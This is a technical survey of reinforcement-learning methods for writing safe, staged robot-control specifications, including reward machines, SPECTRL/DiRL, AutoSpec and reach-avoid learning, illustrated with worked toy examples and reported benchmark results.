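HPRS combines its three classes into a single reward, while *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) keeps its three objectives separate and ranks them. The learner first looks for policies with the highest chance of staying safe. Among those, it looks for the policies most likely to complete a task written in temporal logic, and among the remaining policies, it looks for the highest ordinary reward, which measures the quality of control.

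The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each aim. In each state it discards every action less safe than the safest one, then every remaining action that lowers the chance of completing the task, and chooses among the rest by quality. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, this converges to the policy they want, or one arbitrarily close to it in quality, even if the learner starts with no model of the environment.

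They tested it on a small grid where the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. The robot must reach the right-hand side without ever spending two steps in a row in a certain cell. One route goes through that cell, where a slip leaves the robot stuck for a second step. The other passes between traps that the robot can't leave.

| Route | Chance of staying safe | Chance of completing the task | Chance of both |
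|---|---|---|---|
| Through the marked cell | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Between the traps | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A learner that joins safety and task into one formula maximises the value in the last column, so it takes the route through the marked cell, with a 20 percent chance of breaking the safety rule. Under the strict order, the learner takes the route between the traps. HPRS's base reward would also favour the route through the marked cell, because a safety violation ends the run and the robot then arrives 80 percent of the time on that route, compared with 64 percent on the route between the traps.

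Under a strict order, no gain in the task can make up for any loss of safety. The learner would still take the safe route if it succeeded only one time in a hundred and the other route were safe 99.9 percent of the time. On a real machine, almost any movement carries some risk, so the safest policy may be to stay parked. Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm treats actions as equally safe if their estimated safety differs by less than a tolerance, which they lowered from 0.5 to 0.05 during training. The tolerance lets the robot accept small risks, but the designer has to choose how large those risks can be.

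The ranking can also cause problems for the lower-ranked objectives. In the grid, the robot earns its quality reward in one cell, but the task requires it to keep returning to another. Because the task sets no deadline, the robot can always earn a little more by delaying its next visit, so no policy is optimal. Bozkurt and colleagues solve this by having the robot pick a random permitted action 5 percent of the time in that part of the grid, which guarantees that it eventually makes the visit. This lowers the return from a possible 88 to about 85.

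### Who sets the ranking

In HPRS, the engineer ranks a requirement by choosing its verb. The car's maximum speed is an `encourage` requirement, so the car may exceed it to finish the lap. This is harmless on a model racetrack, but would make the speed limit optional on a public road. Keeping a comfortable distance from the car in front is also optional, and only hitting it counts as a safety violation. A passenger or a traffic lawyer might separate safety from comfort differently.

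The three classes also provide no way to rank requirements within a class, where many conflicts arise, such as those involving the solo car's speed limits. Berducci and colleagues note that a self-driving car must consider more than 200 rules. They tested tasks with at most seven requirements and leave legal and ethical requirements to future work.

### A wrong base reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which behavior is best, but this also means it can't fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior. In the toy boat race, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the finish, and zero at the end of the race. Every course then gains 200 points. The boat that laps the lagoon for 800 steps before finishing scores 540 instead of 340, and the one that heads straight for the line scores 300 instead of 100, so circling is still better by 240 points.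 Potential-based shaping would have prevented the bicycle's problem, which came from the extra reward, but it can't correct a flaw in the original reward like the boat's.

HPRS avoids the lagoon problem by discarding the old reward and writing a new base reward from the target requirement, so the engineer has to specify the target correctly. Berducci and colleagues define lap progress as a function of the car's position. Taken literally, this means a car that backed up across the starting line would register almost 100 percent of a lap. The simulator presumably tracks laps correctly. If it didn't, the potential would be high just behind the line, and shaping would help the learner find that error sooner.

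## Robots with several goals in a fixed order

HPRS allows exactly one target per task, but many jobs have several targets in a fixed order. For example, a warehouse robot has to fetch a part from the store room and then deliver it to a workbench, without ever crossing the wet floor.

As with the robot that calls at the post room, a reward based only on position can't express this job, because position doesn't show which stage the robot has reached. Suppose the robot starts two steps from the bench and can reach the store room by a direct corridor with a wet patch or by a dry side passage that takes 16 steps. If being at the bench earns a point, the robot goes straight there without the part. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the even simpler example of going to a place and coming back.

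A gripper sensor would partly solve the problem, because the robot's state would then show whether it is holding the part. But if a robot has to inspect one machine and then another, nothing about its body shows which machines it has inspected, so it still needs an automaton to keep track.

### Following the robot through the automaton

The automaton for the delivery job has four states:

- *No part* is the starting state. Picking up the part leads to *carrying*.
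- From *carrying*, reaching the bench leads to *delivered*, which earns 1 point and ends the run.
- From *no part* or *carrying*, stepping on the wet floor leads to *failed*, which has no way out.

All other events leave the automaton where it is. A successful run looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot starts near the bench | no part | 0 |
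| 16 | It reaches the store room by the dry passage | no part | 0 |
| 17 | It picks up the part | carrying | 0 |
| 35 | It returns by the dry passage and reaches the bench | delivered | 1 |

A robot that goes straight to the bench arrives at step 2, but the automaton stays in *no part*, so the robot earns nothing however long it waits there. If the robot fetches the part and returns through the corridor, the automaton enters *failed* at the wet patch, and delivering the part afterwards earns nothing.

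### Reward machines

A *reward machine*, introduced in 2018, is an automaton that also gives out rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines it by a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a rule δᵤ that gives the next state, and a rule δᵣ that gives a reward function for each transition. After every action, a separate *labelling function* checks which facts are true, such as "holding the part". The rule δᵤ uses those facts and the machine's current state. Unlike the automaton for the hot-dog robots, a basic reward machine uses yes-or-no facts, not margins.

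Earlier methods usually learned separate value estimates for each machine state. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead give one network both the robot's observations and the machine's state, so any standard learning algorithm works. They also let transitions depend on STL formulas, so an event can extend over time, such as following another car too closely for ten steps.

In their first experiment, a simulated agent had to pick up a key and then open a door, seeing only a 7 × 7 area of the grid at a time. They trained it five times on each grid size, with and without a reward machine, and compared the results using the environment's original reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success and 0 for failure. The counts in the last column are inferred from the average rewards and episode lengths, which are consistent with them.

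| Grid size | Average reward with machine | Average reward without | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.949 | 0.176 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.775 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 | 0.978 | 0.393 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 | 0.979 | 0.197 | 1 of 5 |

The agents with a machine succeeded every time. The poor result for the plain learner on the smallest grid shows how much five runs can vary, so the downward trend is less certain than it looks. The machine changes both the agent's memory and its rewards, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

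Their second experiment shows that a learner can still get stuck between stages even with a machine. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some trained carts stayed on the left and collected about 800 points, although completing the task earned about 3,000. Since the reward favoured the full task, the failure came from too little exploration.

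Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the episode if this formula becomes true:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0).

In words, the cart stays left of centre for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points. But the designers had to know where carts got stuck, much as the designer of a step penalty has to know about the best lagoon. A cart could also escape the rule by crossing the centre once between steps 200 and 400 and going back.

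### Reward between stages

The delivery robot receives no reward until step 35. For tasks with a fixed time limit, Jothimurugan and colleagues show that if the only reward is a 1 at the end of each run that satisfies the specification, the best policy for the reward is also the best for the specification. But as with winning NetHack, an untrained robot will rarely earn that reward by accident. Tasks without a time limit are harder, as the next section explains.

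If the automaton returns to *no part* whenever the robot puts the part down, adding 0.5 points for each pickup lets the robot earn points forever by picking up the same part repeatedly. Potential-based shaping avoids this. If *carrying* has a potential of 0.5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = 1, then picking up the part earns 0.5, putting it down loses 0.5, and delivering it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the whole job is still worth 1 point.

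This still gives the robot no guidance on the 18-step walk to the bench. The designer can add guidance by measuring the robot's distance to the next place it has to reach.

### SPECTRL

SPECTRL, a specification language from 2019, has four constructions:

- `achieve b`: reach a state where b is true.
- `φ ensuring b`: carry out φ, with b true at every step.
- `φ₁; φ₂`: carry out φ₁, then φ₂.
- `φ₁ or φ₂`: carry out either one.

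Here b is a *predicate*, a yes-or-no statement about the state, and φ is a specification built from these pieces. The delivery job is

(achieve holding-part; achieve at-bench) ensuring dry.

The brackets in "achieve holding-part; (achieve at-bench ensuring dry)" limit the ban on wet floor to the time after the robot has the part, so it could take the corridor on its way to the store room. The semicolon also allows the robot to visit the bench first, as long as it goes there again after picking up the part.

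SPECTRL's original compiler turned a specification into a *task monitor*, an automaton with registers that store numbers, such as the smallest clearance from an obstacle so far. A completed run gets a score, much like robustness, computed from these numbers. For an unfinished run, the shaped reward depends first on how many stages the robot completed and then on how close it came to completing the next one. A robot that picks up the part and then gets lost therefore scores at least as high as one that stops just outside the store room.

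### DiRL: one policy for each edge

DiRL, a method from 2021, splits the task up instead of training one policy for all of it. It turns a SPECTRL specification into an *abstract graph*. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is a small reach-avoid task that leads from one region to another.

Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a simulated warehouse robot that starts in region A and must visit corner C1 or C2, then reach B, while avoiding obstacles. The robot cannot go directly from C2 to B. A learner that mostly optimizes for the next reward may still choose C2, because both corners complete the first stage equally well.

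DiRL compares the success probabilities of whole routes. Suppose a robot can go from A to B through either C1 or C2. It reaches C1 in 90 percent of attempts and gets from there to B in 90 percent, so this route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It reaches C2 in 95 percent of attempts but gets from there to B in only 10 percent, so the route succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. DiRL therefore chooses the route through C1, although C2 is easier to reach from A.

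The order of training matters, because a policy for the edge from C1 to B has to practise from realistic starting positions, and nobody knows in advance where in C1 the robot will arrive. DiRL handles this as follows:

1. It trains policies for the edges that leave the starting region and estimates how often each one succeeds.
2. It picks the unexplored region that the robot can reach most reliably, and runs the policies along the best route to collect arrival positions there.
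3. It trains policies for the edges that leave that region, starting from those positions.
4. It repeats this until it has found the best route to the final region.

This is close to Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. The finished controller follows the best route and switches policies at each region.

Splitting the task also gives some protection against reward hacking. An edge policy can still learn from a flawed shaped reward, but DiRL compares routes by how often the robot completes each edge. If a policy earns reward by hovering near C1 without entering it, its success rate is low, and DiRL chooses another route if there is one.

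Jothimurugan and colleagues report that DiRL did better than earlier methods in a simulated pick-and-place task and needed fewer than 400,000 samples (single steps of experience). They also compare it in the warehouse with reward machines, the original SPECTRL compiler and, on all but the longest task, the TLTL reward from the toast experiment. Each leg of the warehouse tasks includes a choice of corners. The training curves cover about 4 million samples for one leg and over 17 million for four, so long tasks still require many samples.

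### Finishing a stage in a bad position

DiRL doesn't guarantee the best overall policy, because each edge policy is trained to arrive anywhere in its target region. Suppose a robot can reach the left end of a long shelf 95 percent of the time, but delivers the part from there only half the time. It can reach the right end 85 percent of the time, and delivers the part from there 90 percent of the time. The overall success rate is 76.5 percent through the right end and only 47.5 percent through the left. An edge policy trained just to reach the shelf goes to the left end, and the next policy is trained only from there.

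The designer can fix this by naming the right end of the shelf as the target, but only if they know the ends differ. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which looks for such fixes automatically.

In the AutoSpec paper's opening example, a robot moves through a grid of nine rooms and has to reach a middle region and then a goal. The specification is correct, and some paths from the middle region lead to the goal. But part of the region lies in a trap that the robot can't leave, so a robot that enters there completes the first stage but can never complete the second. AutoSpec examines the robot's past runs and removes the trap from the middle region, so the first policy learns to reach a part of the region from which the robot can still get to the goal.

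AutoSpec tries four kinds of change on each edge that fails too often, starting with the smallest. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each kind in a nine-room or similar environment designed to require that change. The table lists the two parts of the first kind separately.

| Change to the specification | Problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Part of it is a trap | 15% | 85% |
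| Enlarge the forbidden region | The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | The path is too long to learn at once | 20% | 90% |
| Shrink the region where an edge starts | Some starting positions are hopeless | 40% | 80% |
| Add a route through another region | The direct path is blocked | 0% | Not given |

AutoSpec shrinks a target region by keeping only the part inside the *convex hull* of the states that successful runs reached, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. This works if the trap is at one side, but a trap between two good areas is also inside the hull, so it stays in the target.

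If a region in the middle of a task shrinks, the previous policy learns to reach the better part of it. But if the region is where the whole task starts, the robot may still begin in one of the hopeless positions. In that case, the fourth result's rise from 40 to 80 percent may come partly from no longer counting those runs.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec can therefore make a task stricter but not looser, so it can't correct a specification that forbids something the robot needs to do. It also doesn't add requirements the designer forgot, unless they happen to help the robot learn.

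On a 100-room task with several choices of route, refinement raised DiRL's success rate from near zero to about 60 percent. The task has four stages after the start, so 60 percent overall corresponds to about 88 percent per stage. In randomly generated 100-room layouts, the success rate rose from about 20 to 60 percent, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. Refinement failed with LSTS, which spreads its practice over all the edges at once, because the robot never completed some edges and AutoSpec therefore had no successful runs to learn from. AutoSpec also made a simulated robot arm better at reaching around an invisible wall.

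### The work of writing predicates

AutoSpec can adjust the boundary of a region, but someone has to define the region first. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that a program can evaluate every predicate in every state. Most of the engineering goes into building these predicates, while the specification itself takes one line. For the delivery robot, "dry" needs an up-to-date map of the wet floor, and "holding-part" needs a sensor that can tell whether a closed gripper is holding a part.

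The automaton can also get large. Visiting n places in a fixed order takes n + 1 states, but visiting them in any order takes 2ⁿ, because the automaton needs a separate state for each set of places the robot might already have visited. For ten places, that is 11 states versus 1,024. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write their reward machines by hand partly because automatic translation from temporal logic tends to produce automata too large to read.

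Time limits add to the memory a reward machine needs. Bozkurt and colleagues test a task in which a system must reach one side, then the other, and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Each visit can start a new countdown while an earlier one is still running, so their reward machine keeps a list of clocks that can grow without limit. In practice they fix the length of the list and treat any countdown that doesn't fit as a failure. This prevents the learner from earning full reward by overflowing the list, but it may penalise runs that meet the specification.

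### Reusing policies for related tasks

Training a new policy for every variant of a task takes a lot of computation, especially with one policy per edge. In *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) look for a rule that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next. Their example is an arm that moves a tower block by block. Each move has the same specification, but each block starts a little lower and finishes a little higher than the previous one did.

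The method, called DIBS, fits a polynomial to each weight in the policy network to predict how that weight changes from one task to the next. For example, if a weight is 0.2 for the first task, 0.3 for the second and 0.4 for the third, a straight-line fit predicts 0.5 for the fourth. DIBS first trains a separate "teacher" policy for each training task, then adjusts the polynomials until the policies they generate choose nearly the same actions as the teachers.

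Separately trained teachers can solve similar tasks with very different weights, which would leave no simple pattern to find. DIBS therefore penalises each teacher whose weights are far from the previous teacher's. Without that penalty, the best run on one drone task solved only 3 unseen tasks instead of 26.

Subramanian and colleagues report that, across all their simulated tasks, the share of unseen tasks DIBS solved was 6.19 times that of GenRL, the earlier method of this type, and 3.04 times that of the best of the other methods. A task counted as solved if the policy succeeded in more than 90 percent of 1,000 runs.

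All tasks in a family have the same formula, with shifted goals or starting positions. The training set always includes the family's first and last tasks, so every unseen task lies between tasks the method has already practised. These results therefore don't show that a robot trained on short sequences can handle longer ones. Predicting moves for a taller tower than any in training would be a harder test.

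### What SpecRLBench found

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, did test policies on new and longer formulas. Their benchmark has 19 simulated environments, including a grid of letters, a floor with coloured zones and a robot arm that has to reach or avoid coloured regions. They compared five methods that train one policy to follow many specifications:

- LTL2Action gives the policy the part of the formula that remains to be done.
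- RAD-embeddings gives it a numerical summary of the automaton.
- GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals.
- DeepLTL gives the policy the sequence of subgoals.
- GenZ-LTL gives it only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way.

The table shows success rates in percent, first for formulas of the kind used in training and then for unfamiliar, mostly longer ones.

| Method | Letters | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
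|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

GenZ-LTL probably does so well because its policy treats an unfamiliar formula as a new sequence of familiar subgoals. But the policy can't take the next subgoal into account, so it could finish a stage in a bad position, as with the shelf. This may not hurt its benchmark results much, since the robot can usually reach any zone from any other. Guo and colleagues developed GenZ-LTL themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

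Several methods succeeded less often as the number of stages increased from two to ten. When the robot also had more regions to avoid, even GenZ-LTL's success rate fell. Staying safe was harder in endless tasks. When a robot had to keep visiting two zones and always avoid two others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 46 percent of runs, DeepLTL in 34 percent and GenZ-LTL in 4 percent. Of the three, only GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint in training. The other two use a threshold to decide which actions are too risky, and a threshold that works well for one formula may work badly for another.

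Success also fell and violations rose when Guo and colleagues made the environments harder by replacing a simple wheeled robot with a four-legged one, replacing distance sensors with a camera, or making the zones move. Extending the arm's specification from the gripper to the whole arm had the same effect. The whole-arm specification is more realistic, because an elbow can hit things too, but it needs separate predicates for the arm and the gripper in each region. The arm still only reaches for coloured regions and never has to grasp anything.

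## A simulated lunar lander: reaching the goal as a requirement

Discounting later rewards can make a route that sometimes fails look better than one that always succeeds.

Suppose a robot can take two routes to its goal. Route A gets it there in 5 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck permanently. Route B always gets it there but takes 50 steps. If arrival earns 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, route A is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.86, and route B is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The learner therefore takes route A and fails one time in ten. A larger reward for arriving doesn't help, because it multiplies both values by the same factor. The learner prefers route B only if γ⁴⁵ is greater than 0.9, which requires γ to be above about 0.998. If route B took 500 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9998.

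The requirement "eventually reach the goal" ranks the routes only by their probability of success, so route B ranks higher however long it takes. A single reward given at a deadline also ranks them correctly. If the reward for both routes comes at step 60, route B is better at any γ.

### What a learner can't find out by sampling

Without a deadline, no single discount factor γ works in every environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. The first reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a trap. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the robot moves on to the goal with probability ε at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. If the robot earns a point for every step it spends at the goal and γ is 0.99, the second action has the higher return only if ε is above about 0.01. For any γ, a small enough ε makes the learner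 choose the first action. For some specifications without a time limit, no discounted reward works in every environment, even if it can depend on the robot's whole history.

An algorithm that doesn't use rewards has a different limit, because no algorithm can give the usual learning guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), for "eventually reach the goal". A PAC algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and on the accuracy and confidence required.

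The proof compares two nearly identical worlds. For example, a robot might stand at a door, with a second door farther on from which it can't return. In one world, the first door never opens and the second opens once in a million tries on average. In the other, the first door opens that rarely and the second never opens. A learner that tries each door a thousand times will almost certainly see neither open, in either world. It therefore learns the same policy in both, and in one of them that policy leaves the robot at a door that never opens. More samples don't remove the problem, because the door could open even more rarely.

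The guarantee is possible again if the task has a fixed time limit or the learner knows something about the environment, such as its smallest non-zero probability. For example, if every door that can open does so in at least 1 percent of tries, the learner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that a door cannot open after it fails 299 times in a row.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, turn that exception into a guarantee in the limit. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, which may be false at first but eventually becomes true. Each stage also halves the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. Eventually the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, so only an optimal policy qualifies. The permitted chances of failure have a finite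 sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on. Palasamudram and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Le and others with the first guarantee in the limit for temporal-logic tasks, but that guarantee is only that the policies' success rates approach the optimum.

The result requires a finite number of states and actions, a simulator that can be restarted at will, and enough simulations at each stage to build a model of the environment. An engineer also can't tell when the decisive stage has passed, because that stage depends on the unknown probabilities. The paper gives a worst-case bound on the gap between the best and second-best policies. For a toy environment with ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the permitted error doesn't get that small until stage 193.

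In practice, the algorithm was much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies' success rates settled at a median of stage 2. On one of these, the algorithm found a good policy long before its upper and lower bounds on the success rate could confirm it, because the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

### The best arrival and the worst violation

A lander's position and speed vary continuously, so these results don't cover it directly. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) keep trial-and-error learning but replace the sum of rewards with a score that depends only on the closest a run gets to the goal and its worst safety violation.

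One test system is the Lunar Lander from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. Six numbers describe the lander: its two position coordinates, its angle and the rates at which these three change. At each step the controller fires the left, right or main engine, or none of them.

The designer supplies two functions of the state. The *target margin* l is the lander's distance from a rectangular target region, and is negative inside the region. The *failure margin* g is negative while the lander is safe and positive if it hits the ground or leaves the screen. Lower values are better for both margins, unlike robustness, where higher values are better.

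At each moment, the method takes the larger of two numbers: the present target margin and the worst failure margin so far. The outcome of the run is the smallest result at any moment:

outcome = min over t of max{ l(t), max over k ≤ t of g(k) }.

Here is a run of three steps.

| Step | Target margin | Failure margin | Worst failure margin so far | Larger of target margin and worst failure margin |
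|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The outcome is −0.2, which is negative, so the run is a success. Its size shows how close the lander came to failing on the way. If the failure margin at step 1 had been +0.2, the outcome would have been +0.2, a failure, even though the lander would still have reached the target.

The score doesn't accumulate over time, so the lander can't improve it by hovering near the target, as it could with some of the step-by-step rewards described earlier. For the same reason, a boat that circles forever at a distance of 2 from the finish scores 2, no matter how many laps it completes.

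The *value* V(s) is the lowest outcome that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V(s′) } },

where u is an action and s′ is the state it leads to. The inner part takes the better of arriving now and continuing with the best action. The failure margin then replaces the result if it is larger. Working backwards through the table, the value is −0.5 at step 2, then −0.2 at step 1 and −0.2 at step 0.

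### Why the equation still needs a discount

This equation can have several solutions. Take the circling boat, with a target margin of 2 and a failure margin of −1 at every point of its circle. Any constant value between −1 and 2 satisfies the equation, including negative ones, which would count endless circling as a success. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ·max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V(s′) } }.

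This treats the run as if it had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. For the circling boat, the only solution is now 2. (In one statement of the learning rule, the paper prints a maximum over the next actions, which would select the worst one. This is apparently a slip, since the equation itself has the minimum.)

The discount makes the value pessimistic. The run in the table scores about −0.16 with γ = 0.99, which is still a success, but about +0.23 with γ = 0.9, which wrongly counts as a failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact discounted value can err only in this direction, so the lander can arrive safely from any state that is a success under this value. As γ approaches 1, the set of such states grows towards the true one, under mild conditions.

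A long route can therefore still look worse than it is, but this error is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each action has a predictable result, so it doesn't cover the choice between route A's 90 percent chance and route B's certainty.

A very high γ also slows learning. Hsu and colleagues found that a network trained with γ at 0.99 from the start learned the value poorly, so in some tasks they started γ at 0.8 and raised it gradually.

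### What the lander learned

The proofs that learning converges and that the result is never too optimistic apply to a table with an exact value for every state and action. A table for six continuous numbers would be far too large, so Hsu and colleagues trained a neural network. After 5 million updates, they compared its predictions with what its policy did. A false success is a starting state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy doesn't achieve one. The false-success rate was 20 percent and the false-failure rate was 4 percent, although the theorem rules out false successes for the exact value.

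The lander could get a perfect score without landing. The target margin depends only on position, so crossing the target region at full speed counts as reaching it. The failure margin uses the centre of the craft, so a leg could touch the ground without counting as a crash.

The network was more accurate for a simpler system, a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its false-success rate was 6.6 percent for a car that turns tightly and 7.9 percent for one that turns less tightly. Hsu and colleagues then replaced the network's predictions with the results of running the learned policy forward in the simulator. This eliminates false successes if the simulator is accurate, and the false-failure rates were 4.8 and 2.5 percent. The same check can supervise a second controller, which may act freely as long as the learned policy could still reach the goal afterwards.

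Simulation gives less assurance when there is an opponent. Hsu and colleagues trained policies for two cars in a pursuit game, where an attacker tried to reach a target and a defender tried to catch it. They took starting positions from which the learned attacker beat the learned defender, then tried 59,049 other sequences of moves for the defender. In 33 percent of these positions, at least one sequence stopped the attacker.

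They also compared their method with ordinary discounted costs, using a point that drifts upward and has to steer around obstacles into a box. The ordinary learner did reasonably well when the penalty for a collision was as large as the bonus for arrival, but poorly when the penalty was a tenth as large. On a course with two thin obstacles, it steered into them from many starting points, while the reach-avoid learner was right almost everywhere. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a sum of costs is only a proxy for the task. However, the ordinary learner used a γ of 0.95, while the reach-avoid learner used 0.9999. At 0.95, a bonus 50 steps away is discounted to 8 percent of its original value, so the discount may explain part of the gap.

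### Landing on the least fuel

The reach-avoid value does not account for fuel, so Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy that uses the least fuel among those that reach the goal safely. The usual approach is to reward arrival, penalize fuel use and adjust the weight between them. But Ge and Fan give a small example in which no weight works. In this example, half of the runs begin at A and half at B.

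| Start | Choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Give up | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost policy that always reaches a goal chooses goal 1 from A and goal 3 from B. A learner that maximises the reward minus w times the cost chooses goal 1 only if w is at least 1, and goal 3 only if w is at most 2/3, so no single value of w produces this policy.

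A cap on the average cost fails here too. With the cap set at 20, exactly the right policy's average cost, the learner scores highest by always choosing the high-cost goal 2 from A and giving up in a third of the runs from B. This averages 16.7 points, compared with 15 for the right policy.

The example depends on goal 2 earning twice as many points as goal 1. If every goal earned 20 points, any positive weight below 2/3 would produce the right policy. But discounting can cause the same conflict with a single goal and a single bonus. Suppose a lander close to its target can descend quickly, in 50 steps using 60 units of fuel, or slowly, in 100 steps using 20. A lander farther away can land only by using 110 units over 50 steps. Each unit of fuel subtracts one point, γ is 0.99, and the fuel figures are already discounted. The far lander scores more by attempting the landing than by not trying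 only if the bonus is above about 182 points. The near lander scores more with the slow descent only if the bonus is below about 167, because delay takes more points off a larger bonus, so no single bonus makes the far lander attempt the landing and the near lander save fuel.

### A fuel budget for every start

RC-PPO, a method from So and colleagues, avoids the weight by making fuel part of the state. The lander starts with a fuel budget z, which falls by the amount each action uses. A flag records whether the lander has ever been in an unsafe state. The lander succeeds if it reaches the target without setting the flag or using more fuel than its budget. If it succeeds with a starting budget of z, it has used at most z, so the smallest budget that still succeeds gives the landing that uses the least fuel.

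Training has two phases. In the first, the learner practises with randomly chosen budgets, so that one policy covers them all. In the second, the algorithm refines its estimate of which budgets succeed and, for each starting state, finds the smallest that works by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. In the lander example, it should find a budget of 20 for the near lander and 110 for the far one.

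So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including a quadcopter in a windy city and a fixed-wing aircraft. They report that its reach rate, the share of runs that arrive safely, was similar to that of the best rival methods, and that its cost was up to 57 percent lower. The table shows results for four of the ten methods on the pendulum task, in which a weak motor must swing a pendulum upright.

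| Method | Reach rate | Cost | Cost with large control noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 1.00 | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO (constrained learning) | 1.00 | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| Weighted sum, low weight on cost | 1.00 | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| Weighted sum, high weight on cost | 0.31 | not given | not given |

The paper calls these figures "additional" costs without saying what they are additional to, so the order of the methods is more informative than the ratios. RC-PPO swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but used less energy. With a high weight on cost, the ordinary learner usually didn't reach the goal. None of the 75 combinations of weights that So and colleagues tried for an ordinary reward matched RC-PPO's combination of cost and reach rate.

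The comparison with constrained methods is less convincing, because those methods needed a cap on cost. So and colleagues tried three caps: RC-PPO's own average cost, a third of it, and a tenth of it. The two lower caps may have been impossible to meet, and the only reported RESPO results use the middle cap.

RC-PPO's theory assumes predictable dynamics, and its lead on the pendulum shrank from more than half to about an eighth when the noise was large. So and colleagues also acknowledge that a safe failure and an unsafe one can have the same value. The value records only the best moment of a run. If two landers both get within 5 metres of the target and then drift away, they score the same even if one later crashes.

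### When arrival is a matter of chance

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, no longer assume that the dynamics are predictable. They look for the lowest-cost policy that reaches the goal safely with at least a chosen probability p. Where that probability is unattainable, the learner tries to raise the chance of success instead.

The value function V is −M in the target and M in an unsafe state, where M is a positive constant. In any other state, V is γ times the average value of the next state, capped at a margin. Whenever V is negative, −V/M is a proven lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely.

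Here too, discounting puts the routes in the wrong order. The lower bounds are 0.86 for route A and 0.61 for route B, the same as the discounted returns. Both bounds are correct, since the true probabilities are 0.9 and 1. To fix the order, Pan and colleagues divide each bound by a *compensation factor*, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the time of arrival. The factor is about 0.95 for route A and 0.61 for route B, so the corrected estimates are 0.9 and 1.

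The correction isn't always this exact. If the failed runs on route A crashed at the last step instead of getting stuck, the route's corrected estimate would be 0.8. The network also has to learn the compensation factor from successful runs, which may be rare early in training. Pan and colleagues don't claim that the corrected number is a certified bound, and their algorithm, RAPCPO, uses it only to guide training.

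The main experiments were all simulated and set p to 0.5. On two tasks without noise, RAPCPO reached the goal safely in 78 and 89 percent of runs, compared with 62 and 74 percent for RC-PPO with the same amount of training. On two tasks with noisy actions, RAPCPO reached the goal in about 80 and 94 percent of runs. A version whose value gives no signal until the robot arrives reached it in 44 and 32 percent, so the margins help the learner find the goal.

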